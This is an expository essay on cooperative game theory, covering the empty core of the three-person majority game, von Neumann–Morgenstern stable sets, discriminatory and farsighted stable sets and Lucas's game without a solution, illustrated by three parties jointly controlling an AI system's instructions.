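# Stable sets, bargaining sets and the kernel when the core is empty

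## Why a majority can leave every division unstable

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and how much each member then receives. Like game theory as a whole, it dates from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Its best-known idea is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on for its own members by acting on its own. According to Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007), Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies later put it into the language of games. In some ordinary situations, no such division exists. The standard example is majority rule over a fixed prize. Three other concepts still give an answer there: the stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the bargaining set of Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, and the kernel of Morton Davis and Maschler.

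Suppose three parties, A, B and C, jointly hold one AI system. Any two of them can change its instructions, but none can do so alone. The total benefit of directing the AI is 1. How will they divide this benefit, and will the division last?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a rule of roughly this kind for a joint project. Changing the AI's alignment target (the basic statement of what the AI should aim at) would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. If there were three founders with equal votes, any two could make the change.

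### The game and its vocabulary

The three-person majority game has players A, B and C. A coalition is any group of one, two or all three players. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total that its members can secure for themselves. In this game, v(S) is 0 for one player alone, 1 for any two, and 1 for all three. Adding a third player to a pair doesn't increase its value, because the pair already has a majority.

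Serrano points out that this way of describing a game assumes the players outside a coalition cannot stop it from getting its value. For the jointly held AI, this means A and B can rewrite the instructions and enjoy the full benefit even if C objects.

The simplest version of the theory also assumes transferable utility, which means that players can pass value to each other one for one, as they can with money. How reasonable this is depends on what the parties are dividing when they divide "control". They could divide use of the AI, such as hours of computing time or places in a queue. They could split the income it earns, as shareholders do. Or they could divide influence over what the AI tries to do, with each party's interests given a weight in its objective and the three weights adding up to 1. Only income is money, but the model starts by treating all three as money, even though giving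 another party some weight in the AI's objective may not transfer value one for one.

An imputation is a division of the whole prize that gives each player at least what they could get alone. In the majority game a player acting alone gets nothing, so an imputation is any three non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Examples include the equal split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the division (1/2, 1/2, 0), and (1, 0, 0), in which A takes everything.

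The excess measures a coalition's grounds for complaint at a given imputation. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) defines it as e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S), where x(S) is the total that the members of S receive at the division x. A positive excess means the coalition is getting less than it could secure alone. (Some authors reverse the sign.) At the equal split, A and B together receive 2/3 but could secure 1, so their excess is 1/3. The other two pairs have the same excess. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), A and B have an excess of 0, but A and C together receive only 1/2, so their excess is 1/2. B and C also have an excess of 1/2.

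A pair's excess is 1 minus what its two members hold, which in this game equals the third player's share. For example, A and B could together gain C's whole share by dropping C.

One imputation dominates another if some coalition can secure its members' shares of the first and every member strictly prefers the first to the second. In the majority game only pairs can do this, because a single player can secure nothing and all three players can't gain at once when both divisions add up to 1. So one division dominates another exactly when two of the three players do better in it.

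### Why the core is empty

Grabisch and Lorenzini define the core as the set of divisions of the whole prize at which x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, meaning that no coalition has a positive excess. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) defines it equivalently as the set of imputations that no other imputation dominates. The two definitions agree in the majority game because a pair of players can improve on a division only when they have a positive excess. If A and B have one, they can each add half of it to their present shares, and both are better off. If they have none, they already hold the whole prize between them, and neither can gain except at the other's expense.

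Now try to find a division in the core. Garrido-Merchán (2026) does the sum in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*. A and B must receive at least 1 between them, or they will leave. A and C must also receive at least 1, and so must B and C. Add up the three demands. Each player belongs to two pairs, so each share appears twice, and the total is

2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 3.

But the three shares add up to 1, so the left side is 2. No division can meet all three demands, so the core is empty. The shortcut shows this faster. Each pair's excess is the share of the player left out, and the three shares add up to 1, so at least one pair always has something to gain.

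Olga Bondareva (1963) and Lloyd Shapley (1967) found the general condition of which this is a special case. It assigns each coalition a weight between 0 and 1, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as fractions of time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and every member of a coalition spends the same fraction of time in it. A game is balanced if no such timetable produces more than the full group can, that is, if Σ w(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for every permitted set of weights, where N is the set of all players. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game with transferable utility has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. A game with a nonempty core must be balanced because each coalition receives at least its value at a core division. The weighted sum of the values therefore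 can't exceed the weighted sum of what the coalitions receive, which equals v(N) because each player's share is counted with a total weight of 1. To prove the converse, Bondareva used the duality theory of linear programming and Shapley used convex cones, as *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) notes. The majority game is not balanced. Every player is in two pairs, so a weight of 1/2 on each pair is permitted, and this timetable produces 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, while the full group can produce only 1.

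The figure of 3/2 also measures how far the game is from having a core. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (Zou, Uetz and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on the "cost of stability", the gap between what there is to share and what would satisfy every coalition. The paper deals with shared costs, but the idea also applies to shared benefits. In the majority game the gap is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2. An outside sponsor would have to add that much to the prize so that each party could receive 1/2 and no pair could do better by itself.

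Another way to get a nonempty core is to make the pairs weaker. Suppose that changing the AI's instructions over the third party's objection used up 1/3 of the benefit, leaving the pair with 2/3. Then the equal split would be the only division in the core. If the change used up any less, the core would still be empty.

Friction can also help people reach a lasting bargain in the setting of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain without transaction costs will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, shows that the standard three-party version is strategically equivalent to a majority game in which the pairs may have unequal values, and that the theorem fails exactly when the core of that game is empty. A unanimity rule would also restore a core. In games where each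 coalition either wins or loses, the core consists of the divisions among players with a veto (a result that TU Graz's *13. Exercise Sheet* sets as a problem), and unanimity gives every player the veto that nobody has under majority rule.

### Offers that go round in a circle

An empty core means that for every division there is another that two players both prefer.

A and B start by sharing the benefit equally, at (0.5, 0.5, 0). C, who gets nothing, offers A a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C. A accepts, and the division becomes (0.6, 0, 0.4). B now has nothing and offers C an even split. Both would gain, so C accepts, and the division becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5). A cannot return directly to the even split with B, because B already has 0.5 and would gain nothing. A instead offers C 0.6 and keeps 0.4. C accepts, and the division becomes (0.4, 0, 0.6). A and B can then both gain by returning to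 the original division, (0.5, 0.5, 0).

At each step, two parties gained and had the votes to act, yet after four steps they are back where they started. This is possible because dominance, unlike "larger than", need not be transitive. Aumann (1961) remarks in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* that it usually is not. In the first two steps above, (0.6, 0, 0.4) dominates (1/2, 1/2, 0), and (0, 0.5, 0.5) dominates (0.6, 0, 0.4). But (0, 0.5, 0.5) does not dominate (1/2, 1/2, 0), since only C prefers it.

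Even a fair division is unstable. *split a dollar game*, a LessWrong post, begins with three players who unanimously agree to take a third of a dollar each. Two of them can then conspire to take half each and leave the other with nothing. Likewise, any two of the AI's owners could defect from an equal split and share a gain of 1/3, and only goodwill prevents them from doing so.

A gained a tenth by deserting B and had nothing one move later, so a party with any foresight might have stayed put. This is a fair objection to dominance as a description of how people behave, because dominance compares two divisions and ignores whatever may follow. The core is still empty, but the objection is a reason to use a different test of stability, and there is more than one.

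Even when the core is empty, the parties can stop bargaining and reach an outcome, and their behaviour shows regularities that the core can't explain. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, Moldovanu (1992) models bargaining as a sequence of individual moves without side payments and asks which outcomes survive group deviations that are themselves stable. He finds that if the core is empty, only a two-player coalition can form. In the laboratory, Tremewan and Vanberg saw groups change their agreements often, mostly for immediate gain, although the equal three-way split was also common.

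### Predicting a division and choosing one

According to Serrano, the task of a solution concept is to "predict or recommend" a payoff for each player. Observation can settle, at least in principle, whether a concept correctly predicts what self-interested parties will do. To judge whether it recommends a division worth writing into an agreement, we need to ask, for example, whether the division is fair, or whether all the parties could accept it before they knew who would end up in the majority.

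Serrano uses the core mainly as an example of prediction. Where people can form groups freely, it makes sense to expect a result that no group can upset. When the core is empty, no such result exists. Garrido-Merchán warns that when AI agents with different owners are in a system like the majority game, the owners should expect that no division will be safe from renegotiation. This warning is useful to owners before they sign a contract, but they can't use it to predict which pair will form or on what terms.

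The core is no more useful as a design target here, because it is empty, but designers can relax it. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) is about paying creators for their contributions to AI-generated content. To keep any group of creators from being systematically underpaid, it adopts the least core as its payment rule. The least core is the set of divisions at which the largest excess is as small as possible. In the majority game, the largest excess of any pair equals the largest share that any player holds. That share is at least 1/3, and it is 1/3 only when everyone has the same, so the least core contains only the equal split. The Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what that player adds to the coalitions they might join, is also a third each.

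So the design question looks easy for three equal parties, since most people would probably say a third each without any theory. The equal split is still a poor prediction for parties who care only about their own shares, because any two of them can gain by abandoning it. An agreement that prescribes equal thirds but lets any two parties change the AI's instructions also gives those two the means to undo it. Conversely, (1/2, 1/2, 0) may be a good forecast of what two self-interested parties will do to a third, but C would have no reason to sign an agreement that prescribed it.

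## Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets

Every division in the majority game is dominated by another, so the core is empty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept dominance but applied it to a whole set of divisions. A division outside the set may dominate one inside it, as long as some division in the set dominates the outside one.

### The definition

A set of imputations is a stable set if it meets two conditions:

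- Internal stability: no imputation in the set dominates another imputation in the set.
- External stability: for every imputation outside the set, at least one imputation in the set dominates it.

Together, the two conditions require that the set consist of exactly those imputations that none of its members dominates. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, note that this definition is circular, while that of the core is not. You can test whether a single imputation is in the core by checking it against every coalition. Whether an imputation belongs to a stable set depends on what else is in the set, so you can only propose a complete set and check it. The two conditions always determine whether a proposed set is stable, but they don't guarantee that a stable set exists or that there is only one.

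In the majority game, a stable set can't consist of one division. External stability would require that division to dominate every other. But the core is empty, so two players prefer some other division to it. That leaves at most one player who prefers the original, and one player alone can't make a division dominate another.

Bargaining gives another reason to consider several divisions together. When A and B discuss their shares, each considers what C would offer. If A demands 0.6, leaving B with 0.4, B can go to C and propose an even split. The terms between A and B therefore depend on the alliances each could form with C, even if neither forms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said such alliances had a "virtual" existence and concluded that only the three alliances together, each with its own division, could be stable.

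A stable set always contains the whole core. Nothing dominates a division in the core, so leaving one out would violate external stability. When the core is empty, this fact doesn't help identify a stable set, and we have only the conditions of internal and external stability to work from.

### Standards of behaviour

Von Neumann and Morgenstern read a stable set as a "standard of behavior", an established order that a society accepts. On their account, societies usually accept a variety of divisions that express the same general principle, rather than one rigid division. Internal stability means that the standard is consistent, since nobody can use one acceptable division to overturn another. External stability means that people can use the standard to discredit any division that violates it, since some coalition prefers an acceptable division and has the power to bring it about.

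Even an acceptable division is not safe from every proposal. Suppose the standard is that two partners share equally, and A and B hold 1/2 each. C can still tempt A away by offering 0.6, as in the earlier round of offers. But the resulting division violates the standard, and B and C can replace it with an even split, which conforms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that players who accepted the standard would see C's offer as unsound and ignore it, even though it appears better for A.

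Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, explains the same conditions through beliefs. Suppose all the players agree on which divisions are plausible final outcomes. If a plausible division dominates some division x, then a coalition has both the power and the motive to leave x, so x isn't plausible. Conversely, the players should rule out x only if some plausible division dominates it. The collections of plausible divisions that obey both rules are exactly the stable sets. This interpretation doesn't rely on custom, but it requires all the players to share the same beliefs and doesn't explain how they came to share them.

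### Equal shares for whichever pair forms

In the majority game, the best-known stable set contains three divisions:

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

To prove that it is stable, recall that one division dominates another in this game exactly when two players do better in it.

Internal stability is easy to check. Between (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), A is indifferent, B prefers the first and C prefers the second. Each division is preferred by only one player, so neither dominates the other. The other comparisons are the same with the players' names changed.

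For external stability, take any imputation outside the set. At least two players must hold less than 1/2 in it. Otherwise, two players would hold at least 1/2 each, and since the total is 1, they would hold exactly 1/2 each and the third player nothing, which would put the imputation in the set. Two players who hold less than 1/2 both prefer the member of the set that gives them 1/2 each, so this member dominates the imputation.

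Under this standard, any two of the three holders of the AI may take control and share the benefit equally, while the third gets nothing. The standard treats the three alike only until an alliance forms, and it does not indicate which alliance that will be.

### A fixed share for one party

A second family of stable sets fixes the payoff of one player, say C. For each number c that is at least 0 and less than 1/2, there is a stable set containing every imputation in which C gets exactly c and A and B divide the remaining 1 − c in any way. A or B could take C's place.

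Any two divisions in the same set give C the same amount, so C never prefers one to the other. B loses whatever A gains in moving between them. At most one player can prefer the change, so the set is internally stable.

An imputation outside the set gives C either more than c or less. If C has more, A and B together hold less than 1 − c. They can cut C back to c and share the difference, which makes both better off and produces a division in the set.

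If C has less than c, C needs a partner to return to the set. The poorer of A and B holds at most 1/2. C can keep c and offer that player 1 − c, which is more than 1/2 because c is less than 1/2. Both gain, the other player gets nothing, and the new division is in the set. So members of the set dominate everything outside it.

The proof also shows how C can protect its guaranteed share. Suppose that share is 0.2, and A and B hold 0.4 each. If A and B exclude C and take 0.5 each, C can keep 0.2 by offering A 0.8, which is A's original 0.4 plus B's.

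It also explains why the guarantee must stay below 1/2. Suppose c = 1/2 and A and B divide the prize equally between them, at (1/2, 1/2, 0). C would prefer any division in the set, but none gives A or B more than the 1/2 they already have. Nothing in the set therefore dominates (1/2, 1/2, 0), and external stability fails. Adding this division to the set would make internal stability fail instead, because the set also contains (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and A and B both prefer (1/2, 1/2, 0) to that. Narahari's draft lecture notes, *Game Theory* (2012), mistakenly allow the fixed share to equal half the prize.

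Theorists call these sets discriminatory. *Discriminatory Solutions of n-Person Games* (Owen, 1966) gives the general definition, in which a discriminated player receives the same amount in every division in the solution. C gets nothing if c is 0, but more than an equal third if c is 0.45, which leaves A and B only 0.55 to divide. In both cases, C takes no part in the bargaining. For the jointly held AI, A and B would run the system and bargain over its use, while C would have a fixed entitlement, such as a fifth of the computing time or a weight of 0.2 in the AI's objective.

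The symmetric set and the discriminatory sets are the only stable sets of the three-person majority game.

Both kinds of stable set can also exist when overruling the third party wastes some of the benefit. Muto (1978), in *Stable Sets for Symmetric, n-Person Cooperative Games*, describes the stable sets of three-person games in which a pair secures less than the whole prize. Suppose forcing a change on an unwilling party wastes a tenth of the benefit, so a pair can secure 0.9. In the symmetric stable set, two parties still receive equal amounts, but the third may get anything from 0 to 0.1. There is also a discriminatory stable set in which C always gets exactly 0.1, the amount that A and B would waste by acting without C. A set of this kind, with the third party's share equal to the waste, is stable whenever a pair can secure more than 3/4. If a pair can secure no more than 1/2, the core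 is large enough to be a stable set, and it is the only one.

### What the theory predicts

The symmetric set predicts that two players get 1/2 each and the third gets 0. The discriminatory sets are also stable, and together they contain every possible division, so stability alone does not rule any division out.

Every imputation belongs to at least one discriminatory stable set. Three shares that add up to 1 can't all exceed 1/3, so the smallest is at most 1/3, which is below 1/2 as the discriminated player's share c must be. Setting c equal to the smallest share and treating the player who holds it as the discriminated one gives a stable set that contains the imputation. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is in the set that fixes C's share at 0.1, the equal split is in the set that fixes C's share at 1/3, and (1, 0, 0) is in the set that fixes C's share at 0.

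Knowing that the outcome belongs to some stable set doesn't rule out any division unless we also know which standard of behavior is in force.

A single outcome wouldn't reveal the standard either. The division (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) also belongs to the set that fixes B's share at 0.2, and the equal split belongs to three sets, each fixing a different player's share at 1/3. Repeated observation would be more useful, as long as the standard stayed the same. Every share should be either 1/2 or 0 under the symmetric standard, whereas under a discriminatory standard one player's share should stay constant while the other two vary.

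Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted this abundance of stable sets. They expected the same physical circumstances to allow several established orders, each internally consistent but in conflict with the others, and they thought it a merit of their theory that it could represent this. They made clear that they weren't recommending any of these orders. They wanted to find where the equilibrium of forces lay, without deriving it from a prior principle about what ought to happen.

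### Can custom or an agreement supply the standard?

A defender of the theory can reply that the standard is a separate fact about the parties. It comes from custom in a society and could come from a founding agreement among the owners of an AI. Taking that standard as given, one can then use the theory to work out what follows.

This reply works well in a game where one party has a veto. Suppose A holds the only key to the AI but needs either B or C to sign off on a change. The core gives everything to A, because B and C can undercut each other until one of them will sign for almost nothing. B and C therefore have an obvious reason to act together. One stable set of this game contains every division in which B and C get equal amounts, from nothing up to 1/2 each. The standard here is the familiar understanding that B and C split equally whatever they get out of A. A custom that gave B two-thirds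 of their joint takings would produce a different stable set. Stable sets naturally describe this kind of collusion, which the core leaves out.

The reply is less successful in the majority game. Suppose the agreement always gives C 0.2 and lets A and B settle the rest between themselves. The theory now predicts C's share exactly, but only because the agreement fixed it. It predicts only that A's share lies between 0 and 0.8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the split between A and B to their relative skill in bargaining.

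Another difficulty is that the most natural agreement doesn't count as a standard. Three equal owners might well adopt the rule "a third each, always". That rule permits only one division, and no single division is a stable set here. The equal split doesn't dominate (1/2, 1/2, 0), for example, since only C prefers it. The equal split does belong to the stable set that guarantees C a third, but that set also includes (2/3, 0, 1/3), which nobody who believed in equal thirds would agree to. Yet Tremewan and Vanberg often saw groups choose equal thirds in the laboratory. Either those groups were following a custom that the theory can't represent, or something other than dominance kept them to the equal split.

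In 1953 the economist William Vickrey proposed a test of how firmly a standard holds once the parties have adopted it. Suppose some players break the standard and a coalition then restores an acceptable division. Vickrey called the stable set strong if at least one of the players who broke the standard always ends up worse off than before.

The symmetric set passes this test. If the division is (1/2, 1/2, 0) and A deserts B for C in return for more than 1/2, then B and C each hold less than 1/2, whatever the exact terms. The only acceptable division that dominates the new one is (0, 1/2, 1/2), which leaves A with nothing instead of half the prize. The same would happen to any other deserter, so A has a reason to refuse C's offer.

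The discriminatory sets fail. Suppose C's guarantee is 0.2 and the current division is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). B and C break the standard and take half each, at (0, 0.5, 0.5). A and B can then restore the standard by moving to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which both of them prefer. B has gone from 0.2 to 0.6. C had a temporary gain and is back at 0.2, having lost nothing. B might end up worse off if A drove a harder bargain on the way back, but B could then try again, and C would have no reason to refuse. A standard that gives one party a fixed guarantee therefore needs much more social pressure, or outside enforcement, to keep the other parties in line. (John Harsanyi later objected to stable sets in general because a coalition may make one move only in order to provoke the next.)

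The most serious problem for the reply is that the parties can also change the standard itself. Suppose the owners have agreed to guarantee C 0.2, and A and B hold 0.4 each. A and B then announce that any pair that forms will now share equally, and they take 0.5 each. Under the old standard, C would answer by offering A 0.8, and A would accept. Under the new one, A should expect that (0.8, 0, 0.2) won't last, because B and C would replace it with (0, 0.5, 0.5). So A refuses, and C gets nothing. Both standards are stable in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The outcome depends on which one the parties believe is in force, and the definition has no rule for moving between them.

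An agreement can therefore make the theory's predictions more definite, but only while the parties keep accepting it. If any two of them can change the AI's instructions, C needs a reason to think the same two won't also change the standard.

### A price for each party

The symmetric set is an example of what von Neumann and Morgenstern called a main simple solution. Main simple solutions apply to simple games, where each coalition either wins the whole prize or gets nothing. A winning coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it lose. In the three-person majority game, the minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs.

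The main simple solution assigns each player an amount, chosen so that the amounts for the members of every minimal winning coalition add up to exactly 1. The solution contains one division for each minimal winning coalition, in which its members receive their amounts and everyone else gets nothing. With three players, each pair's amounts must add up to 1, so each amount is 1/2 and the solution is the symmetric set. With five equal parties and a majority of three, each amount is 1/3, and the solution contains ten divisions, one for each possible trio. The amounts can also differ between players. In an apex game, for example, a strong player can win with any one weak partner, and the strong player's amount is higher.

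If such prices exist and a coalition wins exactly when the players outside it lose, the solution is stable. The proof follows the one for three players.

If one division in the solution dominated another, every member of some winning coalition would prefer the first. Everyone who is paid in the second division already receives their full price and can't do better in the first, so the coalition would contain none of them. But those players also form a winning coalition, and two coalitions with no members in common can't both win. Therefore no division in the solution dominates another, and internal stability holds.

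Every imputation outside the solution is dominated by one inside it. If the players who receive less than their prices can win, they contain a minimal winning coalition, and the division that gives its members their prices dominates the imputation. If they can't win, the remaining players can, so those players contain a minimal winning coalition whose members all receive at least their prices. These prices add up to 1, so the members must receive exactly their prices and everyone else must get nothing. The imputation would then be in the solution, which is a contradiction.

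A main simple solution is a more useful prediction than a discriminatory set. It gives a fixed payment for each player's support, and anyone who observes the winning coalition and the payments can check it. But it is only one stable set among others, and it doesn't predict which coalition will win.

Suitable prices don't always exist. Suppose three large parties have two votes each, three small parties have one vote each, and five of the nine votes are enough to win. The three large parties form a minimal winning coalition, so their prices must add up to 1. So do any two large parties and one small party, and their prices must also add up to 1. Replacing any large party with a small one therefore leaves the total unchanged, so all six prices must be 1/3. But one large party and all three small ones also form a minimal winning coalition, and their prices would add up to 4/3 instead of 1, so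 no set of prices satisfies every condition.

The proof can also fail because neither side can win. If four founders hold the AI and any three can change it, two against two is a deadlock. The natural price is 1/3, but the resulting divisions don't form a stable set. None of them dominates (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), because only the last two players would gain and they can't win by themselves. In the symmetric stable set that Muto gives for this game, two players receive one amount and the other two receive the same or a smaller amount. Examples are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and an equal quarter each. This stable set has a different form from the one for three founders, although the rule sounds much the same.

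### Games without a stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that a game could have many stable sets, but wrote that their theory would need a fundamental change if some game had none. They had found stable sets in every case they had examined, and they wanted to prove that every game has one. More than a decade later, nobody knew whether this was true even for five-player games, and many theorists regarded the question as the subject's most important open problem.

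Lloyd Shapley showed in 1952 that stable sets can contain almost arbitrary shapes. John Nash summarised the result by saying that if you sign your name in the space of imputations, some game has a stable set that contains your signature as an isolated part.

Stable sets do not always exist. In *A game with no solution*, Lucas (1968) described a ten-player game that has none. He then published a detailed proof in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (1968).

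In this game the players form five pairs: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. Each pair can secure 1, and all ten players together can secure 5. Some larger coalitions, made up mostly of odd-numbered players, can also secure something. For example, the five odd-numbered players can secure 4, and players 1, 4, 7 and 9 can secure 2.

The core of Lucas's game is not empty. It contains the division that gives 1 to each odd-numbered player and nothing to the others. No coalition can secure more than 1 for each of its odd-numbered members, so none can improve on this division. The game therefore doesn't share the majority game's problem of an empty core. However, its core doesn't dominate every division outside it, and adding further divisions cannot turn it into a stable set.

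The problem comes from a cycle of divisions outside the core. Nisan's account focuses on players 1, 3 and 5. In each division in the cycle, two of them receive 1 each and the third falls short of 1, while players 7 and 9 together receive less than 1. If player 1 falls short, players 1, 4, 7 and 9 can move to a division where player 3 does instead. Player 3 can then pass the shortfall to player 5 with help from 6, 7 and 9, and player 5 can pass it back to player 1 with help from 2, 7 and 9. Nisan compares this to a game of hot potato. Players 7 and 9 gain every time the shortfall moves. Only divisions in the cycle dominate other divisions in the cycle.

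Suppose that a stable set existed:

1. It would have to contain some division from the cycle, since nothing else could dominate the divisions there. Say that it contains x, in which player 1 falls short.
2. Choose a division y that dominates x, in which player 3 falls short. Internal stability keeps y out of the set.
3. Some member z of the set must then dominate y. In z, player 5 falls short.
4. Choose a division w that dominates z, in which player 1 falls short again. It too must be outside the set.
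5. Some member u of the set must dominate w. In u, player 3 falls short.

Players 7 and 9 gain at every step from x to u. Player 1 receives the full amount in u and less in x, and player 4 also does better in u, so u dominates x. But both are in the set, which violates internal stability, so no stable set can exist.

Muto calls the counterexample rather specialised, and most of the later work has looked for stable sets in particular classes of games. That work is slow because no known algorithm finds stable sets in general. Aumann complained in 1987 that each game, or class of games, needed its own mathematical tour de force. The three holders of the AI are not affected, since their game has many stable sets. Larger groups can't be sure of having a stable set, or of having the core to use instead. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* proves that some games with 14 or more players have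 no stable set and an empty core. Much smaller games can also lack a stable set if players can't transfer value to each other.

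## Stable sets for players who look ahead

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of dominance covers only a single move. In 1974 John Harsanyi argued that this is too short-sighted, because a coalition may deliberately move to an unstable division when the next move leads to one it prefers. Theorists have since tried to build stable sets for players who foresee the whole chain of moves. In the majority game, the resulting sets depend heavily on what a departing player can do to those left behind.

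### Harsanyi's criticism

Take a division x in a stable set, and suppose that some coalition S prefers another division y and can bring it about. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's reason for calling x safe has these steps:

1. Since y dominates x, internal stability keeps y out of the stable set.
2. By external stability, some division z in the set dominates y, so another coalition will replace y with z.
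3. The gain that S makes at y will therefore not last.
4. So S has no good reason to leave x.

Harsanyi rejected the last step. If y is only temporary, the members of S should ignore what they get there and compare x with z. If they all do better at z, they should move to y, even if y is worse for them than x, because z will replace it. Internal stability only rules out a coalition profitably going from x to z in one step, so S may still be able to start a process that others finish.

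C's offer of 0.6 to A in the earlier round of offers shows why a player might propose a division it doesn't intend to keep. The offer led to an even split between B and C, which raised C's share from 0 to 0.5. But C needed A's help with the first move, and A ends up with nothing, so the plan fails if A also looks ahead.

Harsanyi replaced ordinary dominance with farsighted dominance. A division z farsightedly dominates x if a chain of moves leads from x to z, each coalition that moves has the power to do so, and all its members are strictly better off at z than at the division they leave. Their payoffs at the divisions in between don't matter. In symbols, the chain is x = y⁰, y¹, …, yᵐ = z, and every member i of the coalition that makes move k must have zᵢ > yᵢᵏ⁻¹. A farsighted stable set satisfies internal and external stability with farsighted dominance in place of ordinary dominance.

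### Almost every division becomes stable

Harsanyi kept the old assumption that a coalition could move to any imputation as long as it could secure its own members' shares of it. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (2008), Sylvain Béal, Jacques Durieu and Philippe Solal worked out the consequences for games with transferable utility in which some coalition smaller than the full group can secure a positive amount. In such a game, every stable set of Harsanyi's kind contains exactly one imputation. An imputation forms such a set if, for some coalition smaller than the full group, every member gets a positive share and the coalition could secure the total of those shares by itself.

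In the majority game, any pair can secure 1, and no pair holds more than 1. So every imputation with at least two positive shares is a stable set by itself. The theorem excludes only (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Consider (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which seems an unlikely place for a majority to settle. Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0), A can get there in two moves:

- A gives up its share and moves to (0, 0, 1). A can secure 0 alone, so Harsanyi's rule lets A choose any imputation in which A gets 0, including one that takes everything from B and gives it to C.
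- A and B, who now have nothing, move to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Both gain.

Similar chains lead to the same division from every other one, so the set containing only that division is externally stable. It is also internally stable, as any set with one element is. But the equal split and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) each form a stable set in the same way. Since each of these divisions can overturn the others, the theory doesn't predict much.

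Ray and Vohra give another example of what goes wrong. Suppose any two players can secure 3 and all three can secure 6. The division (2, 2, 2) is well inside the core, since each pair already has 4. Harsanyi's version nevertheless rejects it and accepts (1, 1, 4), where A and B together get 2 although they could secure 3. This happens because the three players can't all gain by moving from one division of 6 to another. The last move of the chain must therefore come from a smaller coalition that can secure its own part, and no pair can secure the 4 it gets in (2, 2, 2).

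### Who decides what outsiders receive

In the chain to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), A's resignation transferred B's half to C. B and C had no say in it, although together they had a majority. Ray and Vohra trace the odd results to the assumption that a moving coalition can set outsiders' payoffs. This assumption is mostly harmless under ordinary dominance, which considers only the moving coalition's gain from a single move. In a chain of moves, however, outsiders' payoffs after one move determine who will agree to the next.

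Their repair, which they call coalitional sovereignty, tracks which coalitions have formed as well as what each player gets. A coalition that moves can divide among its members whatever it can secure. Coalitions that lose no members stay together and keep their payoffs. In games where a coalition wins everything or nothing, some members may leave a winning coalition. If the rest can still win, they stay together and none of them gets less than before. If they can't, they get nothing until somebody makes another move.

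So A can still leave B, but cannot give B's share to C. If A and B were running the AI as a pair, nobody has a majority after A leaves, and everyone gets 0. If all three were running it together, B and C still have a majority after A leaves, and they divide what A gave up.

This repair also reverses the result for (2, 2, 2). Dissatisfied players can leave any other arrangement, and all three can then agree on the equal split. Every division in the interior of the core, where each smaller coalition gets strictly more than it could secure on its own, is a farsighted stable set by itself.

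### The majority game after the repair

The *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) shows that the three equal-split pairs again form a stable set. External stability needs no new proof, because a single move also counts as a chain.

Internal stability can be checked starting from (1/2, 1/2, 0). No division in the set gives A or B more than 1/2, so neither has a reason to begin a chain. C would like to reach (1/2, 0, 1/2) but can't do anything alone. Even if C formally belongs to a three-party coalition, A and B still have a majority and keep their shares when it leaves. Under Harsanyi's rule, C could have announced the division (0, 1, 0), which would leave A with nothing and therefore willing to form a new pair, but sovereignty rules out this move.

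The discriminatory sets mostly remain stable as well. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Vohra and Ray, 2018) restates the general theorem from the 2015 paper. A group can block if the other players can't win without it. Under the theorem, a discriminatory farsighted stable set exists if some group would lose its power to block if any member left, but keep it if any outsider replaced any member. The theorem excludes games in which the veto players can win by themselves. In the three-person majority game, every pair meets the condition.

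Suppose the standard gives C a fixed share c, where 0 < c < 1/2. If C has more than c, A and B can both walk out, which drops everyone to 0. All three then agree on a division that returns C to c and gives A and B more than they had. If C has less than c, C can get back to c as before, by offering 1 − c to the poorer of A and B. Within the set, A can gain only at B's expense. If A walks out, B and C still have a majority and keep at least what they had, so neither will help A get more.

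But c = 0 no longer works. Suppose A and B run the AI alone, hold 0.5 each, and accept that C always gets nothing. A can leave, which reduces both to 0, and then offer to return for a split of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. B prefers 0.3 to nothing, so (0.7, 0.3, 0) farsightedly dominates (0.5, 0.5, 0), and internal stability fails. Giving C a positive share prevents this, because B and C still form a majority after A leaves. A pair therefore has a reason to give the third party something to protect itself from this threat.

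Together with the equal-split pairs, these sets still contain every division except those in which one player takes everything, as in Harsanyi's version. The repair makes the individual sets more sensible, but an observer who doesn't know which standard the parties follow can't rule out much more than before.

The equal split still isn't a stable standard by itself, because C can't make a first move that would upset (1/2, 1/2, 0). Under a unanimity rule C can, because any player who prefers the equal split can stop the whole project by walking out, and all three then have a reason to accept a third each. Unanimity therefore makes the equal split a stable standard, but it does the same for every other division that gives all three players something.

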